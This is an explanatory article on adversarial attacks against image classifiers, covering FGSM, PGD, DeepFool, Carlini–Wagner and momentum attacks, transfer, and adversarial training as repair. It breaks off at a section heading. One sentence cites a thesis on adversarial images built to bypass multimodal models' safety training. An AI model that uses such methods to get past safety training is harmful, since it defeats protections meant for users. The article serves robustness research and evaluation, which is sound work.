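# Adversarial attacks stronger than the fast gradient sign method, and what they mean for adversarial training and network repair

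## What is an adversarial example, and how does the fast gradient sign method make one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph in which every pixel has changed by an amount too small to notice, but which an image classifier now mislabels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and built such inputs for every network they studied. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes an adversarial example in a single step.

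Researchers have since built much stronger attacks, which they use both to measure how robust a network is and to produce training data for repairing it. A weak attack makes a network look safer than it is, and repairs based on its examples leave in place the errors it missed. The definitions don't imply that a network will overfit more severely to stronger examples, or that stronger attacks will widen the performance gap between good and bad repair methods. Testing these claims requires some care about what "stronger" means.

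### The classifier, the budget and the attacker

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the network's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. It is near zero when the network puts almost all its confidence on y and grows as the confidence moves to other labels. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the slope of the loss along each weight, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attacker can use the same calculation by keeping the weights fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the pixels and changing the pixels to increase the loss.

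If the change has no limit, the attack is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The attacker therefore works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed size of the change in a stated norm. The L∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an L2 budget can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

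The same numerical limit allows very different amounts of change in the two norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12. For scale, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical L2 distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, at about 130.

A small norm is an imperfect stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this limit on the attacker highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it, because it is precise enough to test and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

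The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may be able to query it and see its outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the weights. FGSM is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient. Withholding the weights gives a network only limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues made examples against a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fed them to a second network with smaller layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network. Carlini and colleagues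 recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

### Deriving the step

What the attacker wants is the change δ, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible. For a deep network nobody can usually compute this exactly. FGSM replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation around the clean input:

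L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along input value i, and n is the number of input values. The L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. The size of gᵢ makes no difference to the choice. Putting the terms back together gives

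x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. No other change within the L∞ budget does better on the straight-line approximation. Whether it does well on the true loss depends on how straight the loss is over a distance of ε.

In practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid range of pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. By the same reasoning, an attacker with an L2 budget instead rescales the gradient to length ε, keeping its proportions. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

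A linear classifier with four inputs shows the arithmetic. Let the score be the weighted sum of the inputs with weights (1.5, −2, 0.5, −1), and let a positive score mean class A. The clean input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) belongs to class A and scores 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier gets it right. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM moves each input against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1:

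| Input | Weight | Clean value | Change | New value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.10 |

The score drops by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 5), to −0.2, so the classifier now predicts class B. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 would fail here, because the best L2 step lowers the score by about 0.27 (0.1 times the L2 norm of the weights) and leaves it just above zero.

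In this linear case, FGSM is exact. The score is linear in the input, and the usual logistic loss rises as the score for the true class falls, so the perturbation that lowers that score most also raises the loss most.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the score changes by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε. If the example had 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and the average weight size stayed at 1.25, a change of about 0.0003 per pixel would be enough to cancel a score of 0.3. Clean scores may also grow with more inputs, but the positive and negative contributions in a natural image partly cancel, whereas the changes FGSM makes all push the score in the same direction.

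### What FGSM achieved in 2014

The original experiments tested whether deep networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work on them. When a logistic regression model had to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for this model because the model is linear. With the same ε on all ten digits, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the attacked images wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

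These budgets are large by later standards. An ε of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 that later work commonly uses on colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the attacked digits easily. The 0.1 on CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with an ε on the 0-to-1 scale.

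Results on ImageNet were less dramatic. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites FGSM error rates of around 63–69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Making the step up to sixteen times as long barely changed the error rate, as one would expect if the straight-line approximation becomes unreliable some distance from the clean image. Carlini and colleagues note that the method was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and "was never intended to be a strong attack". By 2019 they could point to many defences that stopped it almost completely, some only by making the gradient misleading.

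### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. If an input that the network already got wrong counts as lost, then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, report that a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 20.87% of clean ImageNet images. It misclassified 94.06% under 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at ε = 0.03. PGD is an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each. Clean accuracy is therefore 79.13% and robust accuracy is 5.94%. Of the images the network classified correctly when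 clean, 5.94/79.13, or 7.5%, were still classified correctly under attack, so the attack success rate is 92.5%.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, and another has 60% and 36%. The attack succeeds on half of the first network's correct answers and on only 40% of the second's, yet the first is right more often with and without an attack. A success rate reported without clean accuracy can therefore make a bad classifier look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues also observe that some papers count any change of label as a success, even when the network had already misclassified the clean input. The 2014 figures above are error rates over all test inputs, so the maxout network's 89.4% corresponds to a robust accuracy of 10.6%.

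Comparing the strength of two attacks requires running both at the same budget in the same norm, on the same model and the same inputs. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so it can make a weak attack look strong. A fragile model can do the same, as can a test set full of images that the network barely classified correctly. The 63–69% for FGSM on ImageNet and the 94% for PGD come from different networks, so comparing them reveals little about how much the extra steps help.

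The list should also include computing effort. *AttackBench* (2024) found that papers proposing new attacks typically showed them beating older ones under different set-ups and with different numbers of calls to the model, and it capped the number of calls to make the comparison fair.

Two attacks with the same success rate may break different images. If each breaks 60 of 100 images, together they may break anywhere from 60 to all 100. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The resulting robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on the share of images that are safe, because a fifth attack might break an image that the other four did not.

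### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of the average, over inputs x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For fixed weights, the attacker looks for the worst change within the budget, which gives the inner maximum. The defender handles the outer minimum by choosing weights for which even that change does little harm. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in one step, and PGD searches for it more thoroughly. If training could drive the whole expression close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network, whatever attack produced it. But this guarantee depends on the true inner maximum, and training uses only the attack's estimate of it.

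Adversarial training follows the formula directly. At every step, it generates new adversarial examples against the current weights and then updates the weights using those examples. It can also serve as a repair method, which is any procedure that changes a trained network so that it classifies adversarial examples correctly. For example, Amerehi and Healy took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further on 10-step PGD examples.

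Fixed augmentation takes less computation because the defender generates adversarial examples only once, from the network before repair, then adds them to the training data and retrains. This removes the inner maximum from the problem, since the changes δ stay fixed as the weights change. But the retrained network can classify the stored examples correctly and still be as easy to attack as before. In the four-input classifier, suppose retraining on the stored adversarial example (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) ends at the weights (1, −0.5, −1.5, 2). The clean input now scores 0.25 and the stored example 0.45, both correct. The absolute weights still sum to 5, however, so a new FGSM step at the same ε of 0.1 lowers the clean input's score from 0.25 to −0.25, and the network misclassifies it.

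Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and FGSM inputs, weighted equally in the loss, and continually regenerated the FGSM inputs. The error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the gain came from the direction of the change.

FGSM examples made against the original, undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made against the trained network itself. At least 19.6% of the test digits could therefore be misclassified after a change of the allowed size, so even by the same paper's results, the 17.9% figure understated the trained network's vulnerability.

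Szegedy and colleagues had earlier tried a method between the two, in which they kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it with new ones.

Other kinds of repair avoid retraining the whole network. Weight editing corrects particular errors by computing a change to a chosen set of weights. Patching keeps the original weights and adds a component that changes the output for the affected inputs.

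## Why do attacks that take many steps succeed more often than one step?

FGSM finds the change within the budget that would most increase the loss if the loss were linear. The loss of a deep network curves, so the slope at the clean image becomes a less accurate guide as the step gets longer. An attack that takes many short steps recomputes the slope after each one and can adjust its direction. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of attack on four undefended ImageNet networks. A single step made the networks misclassify 55–73% of the images, and ten steps made them misclassify more than 98%.

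The advantage of taking many steps depends on having the target network's gradients. When attackers have to build their examples on one network and use them against another, a plain iterative attack often does worse than a single-step one.

### Where the straight line misleads

Let the margin be the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network misclassifies the input when the margin is negative. Suppose the attacker can change one input value by δ, with a budget of ε = 1, and the margin is

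0.2 − 2δ + 2.5δ²

At the clean input the margin is 0.2 and its slope is −2. The straight-line approximation therefore predicts a margin of −1.8 at δ = 1, and FGSM moves all the way there. The true margin at δ = 1 is 0.7, so the network now classifies the input more securely than before the attack. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.2 and recomputes the slope each time does better:

| Position | Change δ | True margin | Slope at that point |
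|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 0.2 | −2 |
| After one step of 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 |
| After two steps of 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| FGSM, one step of 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +3 |

The attack succeeds only where the margin is negative, between about 0.12 and 0.68. The first short step lands in this range, and the second reaches the lowest available margin, where the slope is zero and the attack stops. FGSM's single step goes past the range.

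With a budget of 0.4, FGSM would have succeeded, so a larger budget can lower its success rate. This also happens with real networks. Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1/255 to 40/255 on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network. Iterative attacks soon reached a 100% success rate, while FGSM's success rate fell at the largest budgets. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets FGSM could not get every image misclassified, however large ε was.

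In the one-input example, the attacker could fix FGSM by trying several step lengths. With more inputs, the direction can be wrong as well. Let a and b be the changes to two inputs, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

0.6 − 0.5a + 0.1b − 0.5ab

At the clean input, the margin's slope is −0.5 for a and +0.1 for b, so FGSM raises a and lowers b. This moves the input to (1, −1), where the margin is 0.5. A shorter step in that direction would also fail, because the margin never drops below 0.42 along the line. An attack with steps of 0.25 first moves to (0.25, −0.25), where the slope for b is negative. Its next three steps therefore raise both a and b, passing through (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) to reach (1, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1.

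Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured how much gradients change direction during an attack. On a small undefended network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, the gradients at successive steps pointed in moderately similar directions at first and in less similar directions as the attack went on. A one-step attack uses only the first of these gradients.

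### Repeating the step within the budget

The simplest multi-step attack is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced as a direct extension of FGSM. Later papers also call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. It works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
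3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every pixel so that it stays within ε of its clean value and within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with x₀ as the clean image,

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness step out of 255 and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 iterations for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel that always moves the same way can reach the edge of the budget before the iterations run out. Some pixels don't reach it, and the paper's images show that the iterative methods sometimes settle inside the budget, as the attack on the one-input example did at δ = 0.4.

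PGD uses the same update. After each step, it moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, which is called "projection". For an L∞ budget, this is the clipping in step 4. For an L2 budget, the attacker scales the total change down to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

In current practice, PGD also differs from the basic iterative method in where it starts. The attacker first adds a random offset between −ε and +ε to each pixel, then takes steps that increase the loss. These steps can end at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the budget. Starting from a different point may lead to another maximum. With restarts, the attacker runs the whole attack several times from different random points and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts don't help if every run ends at the same maximum, but if a single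 run breaks an image half the time, three independent runs will break it 87.5% of the time.

According to Durgule, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts ended at similarly high losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible attack that relies only on gradients. The argument is empirical, so it can fail on networks where the runs end at different losses or all get stuck.

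Each step costs one gradient computation. PGD with 20 steps and three restarts therefore needs 60 per image, compared with one for FGSM.

### How much the extra steps gain

The comparison by Dong and colleagues meets most of the conditions for a fair test. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet images for every attack, all of which every network in the study classified correctly when clean. The budget was 16/255 in the L∞ norm throughout, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The success rates when the attacker had full access to the network were:

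| Network | FGSM | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet v2 with 152 layers | 72.9% | 98.6% |

Inception-ResNet v2 looks clearly more robust than the 152-layer ResNet when tested only with FGSM, because the attack fails on 45% of images for Inception-ResNet v2 and 27% for the ResNet. A ten-step attack succeeds on almost every image for both networks, and the ResNet is then more robust by one percentage point.

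The earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show a smaller gain. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at ε = 2/255 but reduced it little further until ε passed 32/255. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48/255. Exact figures are available for random samples of 102 images, a different sample for each attack. At ε = 16/255, FGSM cut accuracy from 85.3% to 36.3%, and the basic iterative method cut it from 81.4% to 28.4%. The attack success rates were therefore about 57% and 65%, if the images that the network misclassified when clean stayed misclassified.

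At the same budget, the basic iterative method breaks about 65% of images on Inception v3 in Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 paper, but all of them in Dong and colleagues' paper. The choice of images doesn't explain the gap, because Dong and colleagues used images that seven networks all classified correctly, which should be harder to break, if anything. The number of steps doesn't explain it either, because Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps, which should do at least as well as the ten in the other paper. A difference in implementation seems the most likely cause, which makes the exact size of the gain from iteration in the 2016 paper hard to trust.

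A third attack in that paper suggests that the choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. The attack is targeted, meaning that it aims for one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label that the network rated least likely for the clean image and changed the pixels to make that label more probable. They used the same step size and number of steps as in the basic iterative method. Accuracy fell to 1.0% at ε = 16/255 and to zero at 8/255, even though targeted attacks are harder. They built the attack because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

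More recent tests of undefended networks often use PGD without also running FGSM. Amerehi and Healy's 92.5% success rate on a ResNet-50, from 2025, came at about half the budget of the 2017 comparison. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) used much smaller budgets to attack a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and weighs them against one another. This version subtracted one set of weights from another to reduce the influence of irrelevant patches. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0%, and PGD changed 33.1% of its predictions at ε = 0.25/255, 63.7% at 0.5/255 and 85.0% at 1/255. Running PGD from three random starts raised these success rates further.

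For those success rates, Takahashi and colleagues counted any change of prediction, even if the network had misclassified the clean image. At the two smallest budgets, the attacker would also have to feed pixel values to the network directly, because an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change of less than one brightness step. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, with a four-layer version of the same design, PGD succeeded on 28.2% of images at 1/255 and 63.2% at 4/255.

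Durgule ran PGD with 20 steps and three restarts on the undefended clothing classifier. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy on 10,000 images fell from 91.61% to exactly zero. In separate runs from a single random start, the network misclassified a large share of the images it had originally classified correctly after the first update, which moved each pixel by only a quarter of the budget. This network is too fragile to be useful for comparing attacks, because even a weak attack will make it misclassify most of the images.

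None of these recent experiments reports FGSM results on the same network, so they don't measure how much PGD improves on FGSM. They do show that undefended networks with newer designs still fail under PGD, in one case at a sixteenth of the budget used in 2017.

### Searching for the smallest successful change

The attacks so far maximise the loss within a fixed budget. Other attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In the one-input example, a loss-maximising attack settles at δ = 0.4, where the margin is lowest, while a distance-minimising attack should stop just past δ = 0.117, where the margin first turns negative and the input is already an adversarial example.

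A distance-minimising attack produces a distance for each image, so one run is enough to evaluate every budget. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is at most the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack found no successful change of size ε or less. The distances must be in the same norm as the budget.

#### DeepFool

DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier, computes the shortest route to that classifier's decision boundary, moves there and repeats. For two classes, let f be a score whose sign determines the label. The algorithm runs as follows:

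1. Compute f and its gradient ∇f at the current point.
2. Add the shortest change that would bring f to zero if f were linear, which is −f · ∇f / ‖∇f‖², where ‖∇f‖ is the L2 length of the gradient.
3. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.
4. Multiply the total change by a little more than 1, to make sure that it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 1.02.

A single pass is exact on the four-input linear classifier from the previous section, which has a score of 0.3 and weights (1.5, −2, 0.5, −1). The squared length of the weights is 7.5, so the pass changes each input by −0.3/7.5 = −0.04 times its weight. The resulting change is (−0.06, 0.08, −0.02, 0.04), with an L2 length of about 0.11. On the curved one-input example, the first pass reaches δ = 0.1 and the second reaches about 0.1167. Increasing the second value by 2% gives 0.119, which succeeds and is close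 to the smallest possible change.

With more than two classes there are several boundaries, and DeepFool moves towards the one that is nearest under the linear approximation. It estimates the distance to each by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the L2 length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose one rival class trails the true class by 0.3 and the gradient difference has length 1, while another trails by 0.6 and the length is 4. The estimated distances are 0.3 and 0.15, so DeepFool moves towards the second class, even though its score is lower.

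Like PGD, DeepFool is greedy. Its creators point out that nothing guarantees it will find the smallest change, although the changes it found in practice were very small. The table gives the average L2 size of the change as a percentage of the L2 size of the image:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 5 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 3.5 |
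| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 4 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | 13 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | 25 |

These ratios overstate how much FGSM loses by taking only one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied to every image the smallest ε that got 90% of them misclassified, so most images received a larger change than they needed, whereas DeepFool stops separately for each image. The comparison also measures FGSM in the L2 norm, although FGSM is built for L∞. The four-input classifier shows both effects. FGSM is exact there and needs only ε = 0.06, a change of L2 length 0.12, which is slightly longer than DeepFool's 0.11. If other images forced the attacker to use ε = 0.1, the length would be 0.2, almost twice DeepFool's, even though no curvature is involved.

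Curvature probably causes part of the gap on ImageNet, but the experiment can't separate its effect from other causes. DeepFool also found slightly smaller changes than the older optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues on all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On LeNet with MNIST, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than four seconds for the older attack and 20 milliseconds for FGSM.

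#### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had turned the search for the smallest change into a trade-off, minimising a weighted sum of the distance and the classification loss and trying different weights until they found the smallest change that worked. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this structure and tested which loss worked best inside it. For a target label t, the L2 version of their attack minimises

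‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( highest Zᵢ(x′) among the labels i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The term g is a margin loss that measures how far the target label's score trails the highest score among the other labels, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, g stops falling at the boundary, so beyond it only the distance term affects the optimization. A larger κ pushes the attack toward an example that the network misclassifies by a wider margin.

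The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms, and the right value differs from image to image. The attack therefore runs as a search within a search:

1. Choose a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum by many gradient steps. A change of variables, which writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping.
3. If the result has the target label, lower c; otherwise, raise it.
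4. Repeat, halving the interval in which c can lie, and keep the smallest successful change.

The four-input classifier has only two classes, so g equals the score until the score reaches zero. For a small c, minimising the sum gives a change of −c/2 times the weights, which leaves a score of 0.3 − 3.75c. The attack fails at c = 0.04, where the score is still 0.15, but at c = 0.08 the score reaches zero and the change is −0.04 times the weights, the same as DeepFool found. Any larger c gives the same change because the classifier is linear. On a deep network, a c that is too large can lead the optimiser to a distant adversarial example when a closer one exists.

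Computing the loss from logits avoids a numerical problem. If the true class leads by 40 in logits, its probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The usual loss and its gradient then become zero, so an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress. The margin loss still has a usable gradient. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, attributes the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack against defensive distillation to its use of logits. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner report that this defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, while their attack succeeded on 100% of images with or without it.

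That 100% isn't comparable to PGD's, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and can always try a larger change. It should be judged by how small its changes are. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack made smaller changes than earlier attacks in every case they tried on undefended networks. On Inception v3, it could get images misclassified by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one brightness step. These attacks were also targeted, which is harder than FGSM's usual task of causing any misclassification.

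The L∞ version needs a different penalty because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient provides no information about the other pixels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes how the attack penalises changes that exceed a threshold and lowers the threshold until it can no longer find a solution. Another version minimises the number of changed pixels by repeatedly running the L2 attack and freezing the pixels that contributed least.

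### Attacking a network the attacker cannot see

To measure transfer to unseen networks, Dong and colleagues built examples on each of their four undefended networks and tested them on the others. They also tested them on three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from attacks on other networks. The table gives the success rates for examples built on Inception v3, with the same images and budget as before. The last column is for MI-FGSM, the momentum attack the paper introduced.

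| Target network | FGSM | Basic iterative method | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2 with 152 layers | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

The basic iterative method succeeded on every image against the network used to create the attack, but it usually transferred to other networks less well than FGSM. FGSM transferred better in 22 of the study's 24 combinations of source network and unseen target. The two exceptions both had Inception v3 as the target. Averaged over the 12 combinations of undefended networks, FGSM succeeded on 28.6% of images and the basic iterative method on 24.2%.

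Dong and colleagues explain why iterative attacks transfer to other networks less well than FGSM by comparing an attack to training. Two networks that learn the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small irregular pockets of error that the other lacks. FGSM takes one coarse step and "underfits" the source network. An iterative attack follows the source's gradients closely enough to end up in a pocket that only the source has. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, the transfer rate of the basic iterative method gradually fell.

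#### What momentum changes

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, moves according to a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. Setting μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. The attack transferred best with μ = 1, which weights all past gradients equally. The step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

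Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel over four steps are +3, +2, −1 and +2. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, up, down and up, so it ends two steps up. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4 and then 6, so it moves the pixel up all four times. The negative slope at the third step, which may reflect a quirk of the source network, does not reverse the movement.

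On the source networks, MI-FGSM's success rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the basic iterative method's. Its average transfer rate between undefended networks was 52.4%, more than twice that of the basic iterative method. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the earlier finding as a general pattern, that "stronger adversaries are typically less transferable". MI-FGSM is a counterexample, since it almost always succeeds on the source networks and transfers better than either of the other two attacks.

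A second explanation, which Dong and colleagues mention, is that steadier directions produce a larger total change in the L2 norm, and this alone may help transfer. In the pixel example, four moves in the same direction use the pixel's whole budget, whereas the basic iterative method used half of it. FGSM always uses the full budget on every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so the same explanation could account for part of its advantage over plain iteration. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks that match in L2 size as well as in ε.

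Attacking several networks at once gives better evidence for the overfitting explanation. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three undefended networks and tested the examples on a fourth, the basic iterative method transferred better than FGSM in all four cases. With Inception v3 as the fourth network, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, the basic iterative method on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. An iterative attack on three networks can't rely on the peculiarities of one, and extra steps then also help against the fourth. With six networks as sources, MI-FGSM succeeded on 23–40% of images against adversarially trained networks, compared with 6–15% for FGSM. The approach won both attack tracks of a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference.

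Kurakin and colleagues found a similar reversal without changing the network. They printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to the same Inception v3. At ε = 16/255, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method and 72.2% of those from the least-likely-class attack. The least-likely-class attack had been the strongest on the original files but was the weakest on the photographs. Its finer adjustments depended on exact pixel values, which this process changes.

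High confidence on the source network does not reliably predict whether an adversarial example will still work after it is photographed or given to another network. Kurakin and colleagues selected iterative examples that the network misclassified with a probability of at least 0.8, and 60.0% of them no longer fooled it once photographed, a larger share than in the random sample. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, built high-confidence examples on an ordinary network and found that they transferred to a defensively distilled one.

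These results also matter for fixed augmentation, because once retraining changes the weights, the stored adversarial examples are in effect transfer attacks on a new network. The examples that worked best against the old weights may depend on details that retraining has removed. However, a repaired network is usually closer to its original than Inception v3 is to a ResNet, so the examples could lose much less strength than the table shows.

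#### Later work on transfer

Researchers have continued to build on momentum. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) observes that the methods that transfer well all combine gradients from several points, and its own attack also samples extra points around the current image at each step. Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, add information from different regions within the image and report success rates 10% higher on average than earlier attacks. Both papers propose a new attack, and *AttackBench* found that such papers often compare attacks under unequal conditions.

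The problem that Dong and colleagues described also occurs in multimodal language models. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin found that images built to bypass one model's safety training often fail on other models because they tend to rely on features specific to the first.

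## How are the strongest attacks built, and how can one tell that an attack is strong enough?

PGD fools undefended networks on almost every image, but a network on which it fails isn't necessarily robust. The step size may be wrong, the gradient may have shrunk to zero, or the defence may have made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The strongest general-purpose attacks adjust their own step size, use losses whose gradients don't vanish, and combine several kinds of search. Even these attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a defence with an unusual design needs an attack built for it.

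### How PGD fails

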